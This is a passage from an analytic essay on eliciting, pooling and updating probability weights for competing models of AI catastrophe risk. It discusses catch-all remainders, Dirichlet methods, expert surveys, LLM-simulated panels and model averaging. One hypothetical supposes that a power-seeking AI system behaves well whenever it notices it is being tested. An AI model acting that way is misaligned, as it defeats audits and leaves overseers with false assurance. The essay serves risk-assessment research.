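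The rule also covers an expert who kept no remainder. She has to take D's 0.10 from A, B and C in proportion to their probabilities, which leaves them with 0.315, 0.18 and 0.405. Their ratios stay the same, but she has changed her price for every ticket without learning anything about A, B or C. Maurice Bartlett made a similar complaint to Lindley in the 1962 discussion, saying it would be inconsistent for a prior probability to be zero one day and more than zero the next. Keeping a remainder avoids this inconsistency.

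Shimony's "tempering condition" requires that every seriously proposed hypothesis start with enough probability to have a chance of being accepted later. If D started at 0.001 and the result of each proxy question favoured it two to one over everything else, it would need ten results to overtake the rest combined. Starting at 0.10, it would need four. Applying the condition means deciding which proposals are serious. In *Vindication*, Shimony suggests that they are the ones made in circumstances that have produced good guesses before. On a narrow reading, only people with the right credentials can make them. He prefers a broader reading, which admits anyone whose work meets the standards of the institutions that grant the credentials. The broader reading suits AI risk, where influential accounts often appear outside academic journals, as *AI 2027* did.

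One of the philosopher John Earman's two objections to taking new theories out of a catch-all is that its probability runs out. D has taken two-thirds of the 0.15 remainder, so the next model can get at most 0.05, however good it is. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never giving the catch-all a definite size, but an elicitor who has written down 0.15 can't use their answer. He would have to ask the expert for a new remainder each time a model is added.

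Earman's other objection is that a radically new theory can change how scientists see the old ones. In the food inspector's case, after five positive tests she thinks a careless kitchen is millions of times more likely than a careful one. Once she suspects the strips are faulty, the tests are almost no evidence about the kitchen, and the odds return to nearly even. Wenmackers and Romeijn can still keep the old ratio fixed because each of their hypotheses includes a definite rate of positive tests, so "careful kitchen" is short for "careful kitchen and working strips". Experts rarely define risk models this precisely.

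Something similar could happen to A and C. The expert might prefer C partly because audits haven't caught any AI system seeking power, a record she considers half as likely under A as under C. A colleague might then point out that a power-seeking system could behave well whenever it notices a test. If she then decides that a clean record is equally likely under both models, the ratio of A's weight to C's should double, from 0.78 to 1.56. Their combined weight of 0.68 would split into 0.41 for A and 0.27 for C. She would have changed these weights without seeing a new audit or a new risk model.

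*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates the expansion of a person's awareness at such a moment from any ordinary updating she also does on what she has learned. The old ratios stay the same only if that updating changes nothing. A changed ratio therefore doesn't refute reverse Bayesianism, which also makes the rule harder to test.

Christoph Becker and colleagues tested reverse Bayesianism in two experiments, published in 2022, in which participants encountered outcomes they could not have foreseen. The participants' beliefs did not systematically depart from the rule, but people didn't seem to expect an unknown outcome until one appeared. This is modest support for the rule, since a surprise in a laboratory usually gives people no reason to doubt what they already knew. After naming D, an elicitor should ask for the ratios of A, B and C again rather than assume they are unchanged.

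### Estimating the remainder from a record of surprises

If the listed models have made forecasts that a referee could check, their record provides some evidence of how often an unlisted model might do better. Suppose that A, B and C have all made forecasts on ten proxy questions, and that A forecast best on three, B on two and C on five. Statisticians have two well-developed ways to reserve some probability for an unlisted model forecasting best on the eleventh.

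An ordinary Dirichlet distribution handles this badly, because its results depend on the number of models. Suppose an analyst gives each model a starting parameter of 1 and adds 1 for every win. With three models on the list and A taking 3 of the 10 wins, A's average weight is 4/13, or 0.31. If the analyst adds seven imaginary models, A's weight falls to 4/20, or 0.20, and the imaginary models receive 0.35 between them, even though they have made no forecasts.

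Peter Walley, who developed the theory of lower and upper betting prices, published a remedy in 1996. His example was a bag of marbles whose colours nobody knows before the first draw. In his imprecise Dirichlet model, the analyst fixes only the total of the starting parameters, s, and considers every possible way of dividing it among the models. A model with n wins out of N questions then has a weight between

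n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s).

With s = 2, A's weight lies between 3/12 and 5/12. An unlisted model has no wins, so its weight lies between 0 and 2/12. These limits do not depend on how many unlisted models the analyst imagines.

The Dirichlet process gives a single number instead of a range. It extends the Dirichlet distribution to an unlimited supply of categories and has one parameter, θ. After T questions, the probability that the next best forecast comes from a new model is θ/(T + θ), and a model that has won n times has a probability of n/(T + θ). Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, pictures the rule as an urn containing a black ball of weight θ. Whenever someone draws a coloured ball, it goes back with another of the same colour. Whenever someone draws the black ball, it goes back with a ball of a new colour. The table compares the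 results for the eleventh question:

| Method | A | B | C | Unlisted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wins so far | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Dirichlet process, θ = 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The Dirichlet process puts the unlisted model at the top of Walley's range and the listed ones at the bottom of theirs.

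Both methods assume that the order of the results doesn't matter, so a win in the first question counts as much as a win in the tenth. This is doubtful for AI, where a model that forecast well in 2023 may describe today's systems badly. Both methods also ignore how often new models have won. If seven different models had won the ten questions, most people would expect another newcomer soon, but θ = 2 would still give a probability of 0.17 that a new model wins the next question. Walley's lower limit for an unlisted model would still be 0, so an expert who followed it would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out if an unlisted model wins.

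Adding a second parameter, α, to the Dirichlet process makes the probability of a new winner depend on how many different models have won so far. If k different models have won, that probability is (αk + θ)/(T + θ), and the probability of each earlier winner is slightly lower to compensate. With α = 0.25, θ = 2 and T = 10, the probability of a new winner is 0.23 after three different winners and 0.31 after seven.

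These rules also bear on reverse Bayesianism and on Earman's worry that the probability reserved for new models will run out. Schipper proves that the one- and two-parameter versions both keep the ratios between known objects fixed when a new one appears. If D wins the eleventh question, then with θ = 2 and no α, the weights of A, B and C become 3/13, 2/13 and 5/13, in the same proportions as before. D gets 1/13, and the probability of another new model is 2/13, or 0.15. It was 0.17 before D appeared, so naming a model only slightly reduces the probability left for the next one.

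### Finding s and θ

Walley gave arguments for setting s at 1 and at 2, but an elicitor can also ask the expert questions that reveal her own s. The gap between the lower and upper limits is s/(N + s), which starts at 1 and shrinks to one half after s questions. An expert who would want to see two results before her range halved has an s of 2. The elicitor can check this against the prices she gives after ten questions. If she would buy a ticket on A winning next for up to $25 and sell it for $42 or more, the gap is $17 and s is again about 2. A gap of $30 would imply an s of about 4.

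For θ, the elicitor can offer a ticket that pays $100 if an unlisted model forecasts best on the next question. If the expert would swap it for an urn in which a share r of the balls is red, then after T questions

θ = T × r/(1 − r).

An urn with 17 red balls out of 100 gives a θ of about 2. Schipper obtains θ from the sum of money a person would accept in place of such a bet, but this requires knowing how much she values money, which the urn does not. Another way to find θ is to ask her in advance how many different models will win at least one of ten questions. The expected number is about three if θ is 1, four if θ is 2 and six if θ is 5.

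A model that nobody has written down makes no forecasts, so a referee needs a rule for what counts as a win for an unlisted model. The organisers could invite anyone to submit forecasts on each question and count a win for an unlisted model whenever an outside entry comes closest. But many entries would win by luck, so the count would overstate how often someone had a better model.

Even a well-settled count measures only forecasting performance, so French's objection to outperformance weights applies here too. An expert could expect a newcomer to win the next question and still be confident that one of the three conditions will hold. Seeing 0.17 can prompt her to reconsider a remainder of 0.01, but she shouldn't copy it into the mixture formula. Schipper sees a use for such rules in research on existential risk, which deals with novel events and has only a short written history. He treats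 them as a way to make someone's beliefs about novelty explicit, a more modest aim than measuring how novel the future will be.

### People overlook what isn't listed

Experts usually have no record of surprises to work from, so they have to judge the remainder, and people tend to make it too small. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs listed reasons a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, and ended with "all other problems". People who saw the full tree gave this last branch 7.8% of the failures on average. Others saw a version without the branches for the starting system, ignition system and vandalism. To agree with the first group, they should have given "all other problems" 46.8%. They gave it 14%, and assigned most of the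 missing share to the causes still listed.

Experienced mechanics also gave too little probability to the missing branches. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same bias among hospitality managers judging why a restaurant might fail. Support theory would predict this bias, but some of the effect may come from how people sort causes rather than from a failure to think of them. Someone who doesn't see a branch for the ignition system may count a worn spark plug as an engine problem.

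If our expert underestimates the remainder as badly as the people who saw the shortened tree, her 0.15 should be about 0.50. A, B and C would then contribute only 7%, and the mixture could be anywhere from 7% to 57%. This extrapolation is crude, because the researchers knew which branches they had removed, but no one knows what is missing from a list of AI risk models. Listing "none of these" as a fourth option next to A, B and C also creates a bias in the other direction, because the pull toward equal shares will draw its weight toward 0.25. If the pull has a strength of 0.24, as assumed in the earlier example of splitting B, a stated remainder of 0.15 would correspond to a considered weight of 0.12.

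An elicitor can measure the first bias by repeating the car experiment with risk models. Half of a panel would see A, B, C, D and the remainder, and the other half the same list without D. If the first half gives D 0.10 and the remainder 0.05, the second half should give the remainder 0.15. An answer of 0.07 would show that the panel neglects whatever the elicitor leaves out, and that its remainder for the full list is probably also too low. With only one expert, the elicitor could ask her to spend ten minutes listing mechanisms that A, B and C don't cover before she compares the ticket with the urn.

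## How are the weights of disagreeing experts combined?

An elicitor who asks several experts to weigh A, B and C will get several sets of weights, and a policymaker usually wants one. Statisticians call combining the sets "pooling". Most pooling methods give nearly the same answer when experts nearly agree, but experts disagree widely about AI risk, so the choice of method can matter.

### How far apart are the estimates?

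The table gives the median answers from four groups, one of them made up of machines:

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", no date | 5% |
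| 241 language models | November 2026 | Same wording as for the researchers | 10% |

The tournament figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the forecasters last revised their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The last row comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), in which Kauk asked the language models the researchers' question word for word.

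The medians don't show most of the disagreement. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Their mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

Estimates of AI risk differ partly because they answer different questions. The superforecasters who gave 0.38% for extinction gave 2.13% for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In a later survey they put extinction at about 0.2%, but at 1% if AI matches human abilities by 2070. One AI safety researcher puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and largely agrees with a colleague that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction. Someone quoting this researcher's "AI risk" could fairly give either 35%, for a takeover, or about 9%, for extinction from a takeover.

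The answer format can change the result. When the institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another. The versions differed in the example probabilities they gave and in whether people answered in percentages or odds. An urn with 100 balls has a similar problem, because the smallest answer it allows above zero is 1%.

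Estimates also depend on who gives them. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI. A survey in February 2026 covered leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. People who have made AI safety their career probably see more danger than AI researchers in general, so a difference between this survey and the one from 2023 wouldn't show that opinion had shifted.

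### Averaging two experts

Suppose the elicitor has dealt with these problems, and two experts still disagree about the same three carefully defined models. Their weights are invented:

| | A | B | C | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical expert | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 4.4% |
| Concerned expert | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 29.1% |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.475 | 16.7% |
| Geometric pool | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 15.7% |

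The arithmetic pool is the plain average of each column. For the geometric pool, the analyst multiplies the two weights for each model, takes the square root, and divides each root by the sum of all the roots so the results add up to 1. For B, the square root of 0.05 × 0.50 is 0.158. The three square roots add up to 0.650, so B's pooled weight is 0.158/0.650, or 0.24.

The two mixtures are only a percentage point apart, but this is partly luck. Under the geometric rule, any expert can veto a model by giving it a weight of 0. If the sceptical expert had given B a weight of 0 and C a weight of 0.90, the geometric pool would also give B a weight of 0. The geometric mixture would then fall to 4.6%, while the arithmetic mixture would still be 15.5%.

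The arithmetic pool is convenient because the order of the steps doesn't matter. The experts' overall probabilities, 4.35% and 29.1%, average to 16.7%, and averaging their weights first gives the same figure. With the geometric rule, pooling the weights gives 15.7%, but pooling the overall probabilities gives 12.0%. An analyst would need some other basis for deciding which figure is the panel's view.

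The geometric pool instead gives the same weights whether the analyst updates each expert's weights on new evidence and then pools them, or pools first and then updates. Suppose the proxy event occurs, and AI doubles the speed of research at a leading AI company. This event had probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 under A, B and C. The geometric weights are then 0.37, 0.52 and 0.11 in either order. Under the arithmetic rule, B's weight is 0.47 if the analyst updates first and 0.59 if she pools first, and the corresponding mixture probabilities are 26% and 33%.

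This conflict disappears if the analyst also changes how much she trusts each expert. The concerned expert's weights implied a 66% chance of the event, and the sceptic's implied 18%. If the analyst started with equal trust in them, she should now give the concerned expert 0.66/(0.66 + 0.18), or 79%, of her trust. Averaging with those shares gives 33% by either route. Statisticians showed in the 1980s that without such an adjustment, essentially the only rule with both properties is to follow a single expert and ignore the rest.

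### What the experts' numbers represent

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the correct rule depends on how the experts arrived at their numbers, so such formal properties don't settle the choice. Averaging is right when the numbers describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. If two experts started from the same prior probability and saw separate evidence about the same case, the analyst should multiply their odds and correct for the shared prior. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the arithmetic average is 0.55, the geometric pool is 0.57, and multiplying the odds with an even prior gives 0.63.

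The differences are much larger for our two experts. If both started from a 50% chance of catastrophe, and separate evidence lowered it to 4.35% for one and 29.1% for the other, the combined probability is 1.8%. This is lower than either expert's own figure because each has evidence the other lacks. If both started from 10%, the concerned expert's evidence instead raised the probability to 29.1%, and the combined probability is about 14%.

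Neither condition fits AI risk well. Experts have mostly read the same papers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration found that sceptics and concerned participants had different starting assumptions. It seems more natural to treat the two experts' weights as alternative readings of shared evidence, and to suppose that the analyst would adopt the better one if she could identify it. This favours the arithmetic pool, though only as an approximation, since both experts could be wrong.

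### A dispute over 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. One entrant surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss the subject, asking for the probability of each step in a chain much like Carlsmith's. The entrant then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers together. The geometric mean of the forecasts' odds was equivalent to a probability of 1.6%. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and the entrant concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

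The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.6%. Critics objected to the choice of mean and to the way the computer mixed answers from different people.

Mixing the answers breaks up each person's view of the world. One critic imagined a person who gives every one of six steps a 10% chance and another who gives every step 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer draws each step from either person at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because nearly every imaginary forecast contains several of the first person's low numbers. In the real survey the effect was smaller:

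| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Steps mixed across people | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's steps kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together raises the estimate less than twofold, while using a different mean raises it at least sixfold. Most of the dispute is therefore about which mean is right.

The arithmetic mean is right when the numbers describe possible states of the world, as a simple bet shows. Suppose that someone wins $80 if two coins both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. Her chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so she gains $5 on average and should take the bet. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, which would lead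 her to refuse.

The geometric mean is a reasonable way to combine forecasts from people with similar knowledge. In two large comparisons on past questions, it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. But one of its advocates recommends the arithmetic mean for combining models whose assumptions exclude one another, as those of A, B and C do. The entrant described the 5,000 results as worlds we might live in, which calls for the arithmetic mean, but took their geometric mean, as if they were forecasts.

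The entrant replied that either mean is defensible, and that the full distribution matters more than any average. A foundation might spend its money differently if it thought the risk was probably tiny but possibly enormous than if it thought the risk was simply 10%.

### Two camps behind one average

The pooled figure of 16.7% is nearly four times the sceptical expert's estimate and just over half the concerned expert's. An analyst who reports it with a margin of a few points on either side would describe a view that neither expert holds.

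The spread around a pooled figure has two sources, which add up:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

Suppose each expert holds her weights with a precision κ of 10. The standard deviation of her mixture is then about 3 percentage points for the sceptic and 6 for the concerned expert. The average of the two variances is 0.0025 and the variance of the experts' means is 0.0153, so disagreement accounts for 86% of the total variance. If both experts were ten times as precise, it would account for 98%, and the overall standard deviation would fall only from 13.4 points to 12.5. Further work on each expert's own range would therefore do little to narrow the result, but evidence about which expert is right could narrow it a lot.

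The experts' disagreement can also matter for policy. In the earlier example, a brake on automated AI research cuts the risk under B by 20 percentage points. That lowers overall risk by 5.5 points under the pooled weights, 1 point under the sceptic's and 10 under the concerned expert's. Suppose the brake's drawbacks are as bad as 3 points of risk. Under the pooled weights it has a net gain of 2.5 points, but this average doesn't show that one of the two experts thinks the brake is a waste. If the analyst could first learn which expert was right, she would use the brake only in the concerned expert's case, for a net gain of 7 points half the time, or 3.5 on average. That is one point more than she gets by using the brake without knowing, so settling the disagreement is worth up to one point of risk.

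Real groups divide in the same way. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the other side's was 20%. The average of the two, about 10%, happens to match the language models' median, but it is about 80 times the sceptics' figure and half the other side's. An analyst who finds two camps like these should report each camp's weights alongside the pooled weights.

### Keeping the whole set of weights

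Some statisticians decline to average at all. In credal model averaging, the analyst keeps every set of starting weights that the experts consider reasonable, runs the calculation with all of them, and reports the lowest and highest results. Corani and Mignatti (2014), in *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, used the method to predict where Alpine marmots dig their burrows. They had six features of the landscape, such as altitude and slope, and each possible combination of features made a different model. Three people who knew the species or the data gave the probability that each feature belonged in the model, either as a single number or as a range:

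| | Altitude | Slope | Soil cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Second expert | 0.80–0.95 | 0.70–0.95 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Third expert | 0.90–0.95 | 0.05–0.10 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Whole range | 0.80–0.95 | 0.05–0.95 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Central value | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The column for slope shows what an average loses. The first expert thought slope was as likely to matter as not, the second was fairly sure that it mattered, and the third was fairly sure that it didn't. The central value of 0.50 makes it look as if they all agreed with the first. Corani and Mignatti say that the single number represents indifference, while the range from 0.05 to 0.95 represents ignorance.

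The ranges also show which conclusions depend on the choice of expert. For some squares of land, the prediction switched between "burrow" and "no burrow" depending on the starting weights. When Corani and Mignatti started from complete ignorance instead of the experts' ranges, between 2% and 8% of squares switched. Ordinary model averaging with equal starting weights was right about 60% of the time on these squares, compared with more than 90% on the rest, and its output didn't indicate that these predictions were less reliable.

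For our two experts, the analyst would keep both sets of weights and every blend of them. The mixture's risk estimate then ranges from 4.4% to 29.1%. Throughout this range, the brake removes more risk than the stricter tests: 1 point versus 0.6 at the sceptical end, and 10 points versus 2.4 at the other. The analyst can therefore report that ranking without pooling the experts' weights. Whether the brake's benefit outweighs a 3-point drawback depends on whom the analyst believes, so the method would leave that question open.

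The method's drawback is that adding experts can never narrow the range. If nine more people agreed with the sceptic, one person's answer would still set the end of the range at 29.1%, and an analyst who reported only the range would hide how isolated that person was. The marmot researchers also had data from 9,429 squares of land, which made them certain that slope mattered whichever expert's views they started from. No comparable data exist for A, B and C, so the experts' disagreement would carry through to the final answer almost unchanged.

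### What discussion changes

An elicitor can ask the experts to exchange views instead of combining their answers with a formula. In the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. A newer version, IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), adds an open discussion between the rounds.

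SaferAI, a non-profit that models AI risk, has used this version to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue, much as Carlsmith did, that numerical estimates make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (December 2025) applied that method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

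The nine experts worked on one scenario, in which a criminal group holds the data of small and medium-sized businesses to ransom. The model had ten parts, such as the number of attackers and the chance that a given step succeeds. For most parts, the experts estimated values for AI systems at five levels of ability, which Murray and colleagues defined by the hardest task a system could solve on a standard test. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts gave a second set of estimates after a workshop led by superforecasters.

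The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no such limit. Experts on an AI risk panel might similarly agree roughly on the weights of A, B and C but not on the number of deaths each would cause.

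The researchers also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as they might if they took disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. An expert with a low correlation was about as confident when nearly everyone disagreed with her as when everyone agreed. She could still be right, because the whole group could be far from the truth.

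Murray and colleagues combined the answers by having a computer repeatedly pick an expert at random and use only that person's estimates for every part of the model. This produces an arithmetic pool and avoids the mixing of answers that critics had objected to in the 2022 essay.

Agreement after discussion may be weak evidence that the experts are right. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels estimated the chance that attackers with AI help could develop working malware. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that the panels' answers to the same questions differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The members of each panel could have agreed perfectly and still differed that much from the other panel. An elicitor should therefore keep the experts' first answers, which show how far apart they were before they influenced one another.

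Discussion also doesn't reliably bring people's estimates of AI risk closer together. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments in teams for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% remained at the end.

### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for weighting some experts more heavily than others. The elicitor chooses quantities whose true values he can look up, and each expert gives three figures for each quantity. She should be 5%, 50% and 95% sure, respectively, that the true value is below them. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values will fall below her first figure, 45% between the first and second, 45% between the second and third, and 5% above the third.

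Let p₁ to p₄ be these expected shares, s₁ to s₄ the shares that actually occur, and N the number of questions. The elicitor calculates

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The expert's calibration score is the probability that someone with perfect judgement would get a result at least this bad by chance. Her say in the pool is proportional to this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, and experts below a chosen cut-off have no say at all.

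The score falls steeply. For 20 questions, with the misses split evenly between high and low, it behaves as follows:

| True values outside the expert's range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.006 |

Suppose the true answer falls outside the sceptical expert's range four times and the concerned expert's eight times, and their ranges are equally narrow. The sceptic then gets 99% of the weight, and the pooled risk is 4.6%. If their results were reversed, the pooled risk would be 28.9%. The estimated risk of catastrophe would therefore depend almost entirely on four questions about matters such as last year's spending on data centres.

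Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on settled questions would be defensible if those who do well on them were also better judges of long-term risk, but the little evidence available doesn't show that they are. Accuracy on the 2022 tournament's settled questions was almost unrelated to how much long-term risk forecasters predicted, so weighting by accuracy would probably leave the pooled estimate close to the equally weighted one.

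Another measure of performance, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. The tournament's superforecasters who ranked in the top fifth of their group on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. Some evidence suggests that people who score well on it are also more accurate about near-term events. But skill at predicting the prevailing opinion is a questionable reason to give a forecaster more weight when that opinion is in dispute.

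Performance weights sometimes make little difference, even in fields with better data. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method with 22 specialists to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. Under strong warming, the performance-weighted median for 2050 was close to the equally weighted median of about 120 millimetres. For a small panel on A, B and C, equal weights seem the better default. The elicitor can still ask the experts questions with known answers and use the results to widen ranges that are too narrow, without choosing between the camps.

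### Language models as experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, and SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine cyber scenarios, so Murray and colleagues also used simulated experts. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists, each with a different description, and compared its answers with those of the nine humans on the ransom scenario.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%. These differences multiplied through the model, so the humans' estimate of how much AI raises total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. For some parts of the model, they estimated that a more capable AI system would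 help criminals less than a weaker one, contrary to their instructions. Murray and colleagues describe all their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

Lorenz and Fritz reran this study and two others with panels running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1. They found the same pattern, with close agreement on probabilities and much less on counts and distant dates. They also found that the personas contributed little. In the first round, answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After feedback, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five experts.

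The models can be accurate when they have good information. Lorenz and Fritz asked them to predict how well AI systems had done on security tests, given the results of other systems. The two strongest models were wrong by only about 5 points on average, but the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true figure only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. No comparable check is possible for a catastrophe, so the models' accuracy on these tests is little evidence of how accurate their weights for A, B and C are.

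The 241 models in Kauk's study gave similar answers, with the middle 90% running only from 3.5% to 15.8%, but Kauk concludes that these are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included published surveys of AI risk, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

Shared errors greatly reduce what a large panel is worth. If every pair of forecasters has errors with a correlation of ρ, then n of them are as informative as

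n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models count as two. The formula applies equally to people, so a hundred experts who formed their views from the same three essays may not be much better than a handful.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to ability, so this might mean that estimates rise with ability, but differences in how companies train their models could also explain it. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate.

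Language models may be more useful for testing questions than for answering them. In the ransom scenario, Lorenz and Fritz noticed that both of their model panels gave oddly low estimates of the size of a payment. The instructions had listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, although the question was only about the size of the payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one panel's answers came within 6% of the human median. An elicitor could test the conditions for A, B and C this way, and fix any that the models misread before using the experts' time.

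## How should the weights change as evidence arrives?

Suppose that by the end of 2028 AI doubles the speed of research at a leading AI company. Models A, B and C gave this proxy event probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. An expert who started with weights of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45 should move toward B, but how far depends on what her weights mean.

Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her weights by the models' probabilities, which gives 0.175, 0.18 and 0.045, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If her weights are instead outperformance probabilities with a precision κ of 10, she adds 1 to B's Dirichlet parameter for its win. This raises it from 2 to 3, while the other two stay at 3.5 and 4.5. She then divides each parameter by the new total of 11 to get her new weights.

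| | A | B | C | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 14.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 27.0% |
| One win for B, κ = 10 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 17.2% |

The two methods even move A's weight in opposite directions. Under Bayes' rule, a model gains weight if it gave the event a higher probability than the mixture did. A gave it 0.5 and the mixture gave it 0.40, so A gains weight. Under the counting method, A loses weight because B came closer.

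Counting wins also ignores how much better the winning forecast was. If A, B and C had given the event probabilities of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49, Bayes' rule would have raised B's weight only from 0.20 to 0.205, while counting wins would still have raised it to 0.27. In the long run, if B forecasts best on 60% of questions, its share of wins settles near 0.6, but the probability of B's condition, a tenfold speedup by the end of 2035, must end at 0 or 1 because the speedup either happens or doesn't.

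An expert whose weights are probabilities of conditions should therefore use Bayes' rule, which doesn't involve κ. Counting wins suits someone who wants to know which model will forecast best next time. French's objection still applies to the 17.2%, because a share of wins isn't the probability of the circumstances in which B's output of 50% is correct.

An analyst using Bayes' rule can go wrong by counting the same news twice. Suppose a second company reports a similar doubling a month later, thanks to the same new AI system. Under all three models, this was very likely once the first company had succeeded, so the weights should barely change. An analyst who multiplied them by 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 again would raise the estimated risk of catastrophe from 27% to 35% on almost no new information.

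The event can also change the models' outputs. In the earlier overlap example, A's 10% combined a one-in-ten chance of runaway research automation, where the risk was 50%, with a risk of about 5.6% otherwise. If the doubling had a probability of 0.9 in the runaway futures, observing it raises the probability of runaway automation under A from 10% to 18%. A's output then rises to 13.6%, and the mixture rises to 28.5%.

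### Averaging when every model is wrong

Bayesian model averaging repeats this calculation for every new observation. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) call the procedure flawed when the true model isn't on the list. With enough data, it puts all the weight on the single model closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how far a model's expected logarithmic score falls short of the best possible one.

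Suppose a referee settles a long series of similar proxy questions, to which A, B and C always give probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and 70% of the events happen. The average shortfall is then 0.08 for A, 0.15 for B and 1.03 for C. A is the least bad, and the weights change as follows:

| Questions settled | A | B | C | Average forecast of the next event | Mixture risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
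| 0 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 19% |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 13% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 10% |

The right forecast is 70%, so the average is better after ten questions than after a hundred. After a hundred, the analyst is practically certain of a model that is wrong by 20 percentage points. The weights don't reveal the error, because they only compare the models with one another. To find it, she would have to compare A's forecast of 50% with the 70 events that happened.

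Yao and colleagues describe another weakness, which affects models with unknown parameters. Suppose a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1, and the modeller starts with a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10. Widening the standard deviation to 100 barely changes the fitted parameter, but it divides the model's final probability by about 10. A modeller who cautiously allowed for a wider range of research speedups in B could lower B's weight in the same way.

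### Stacking and predictive synthesis

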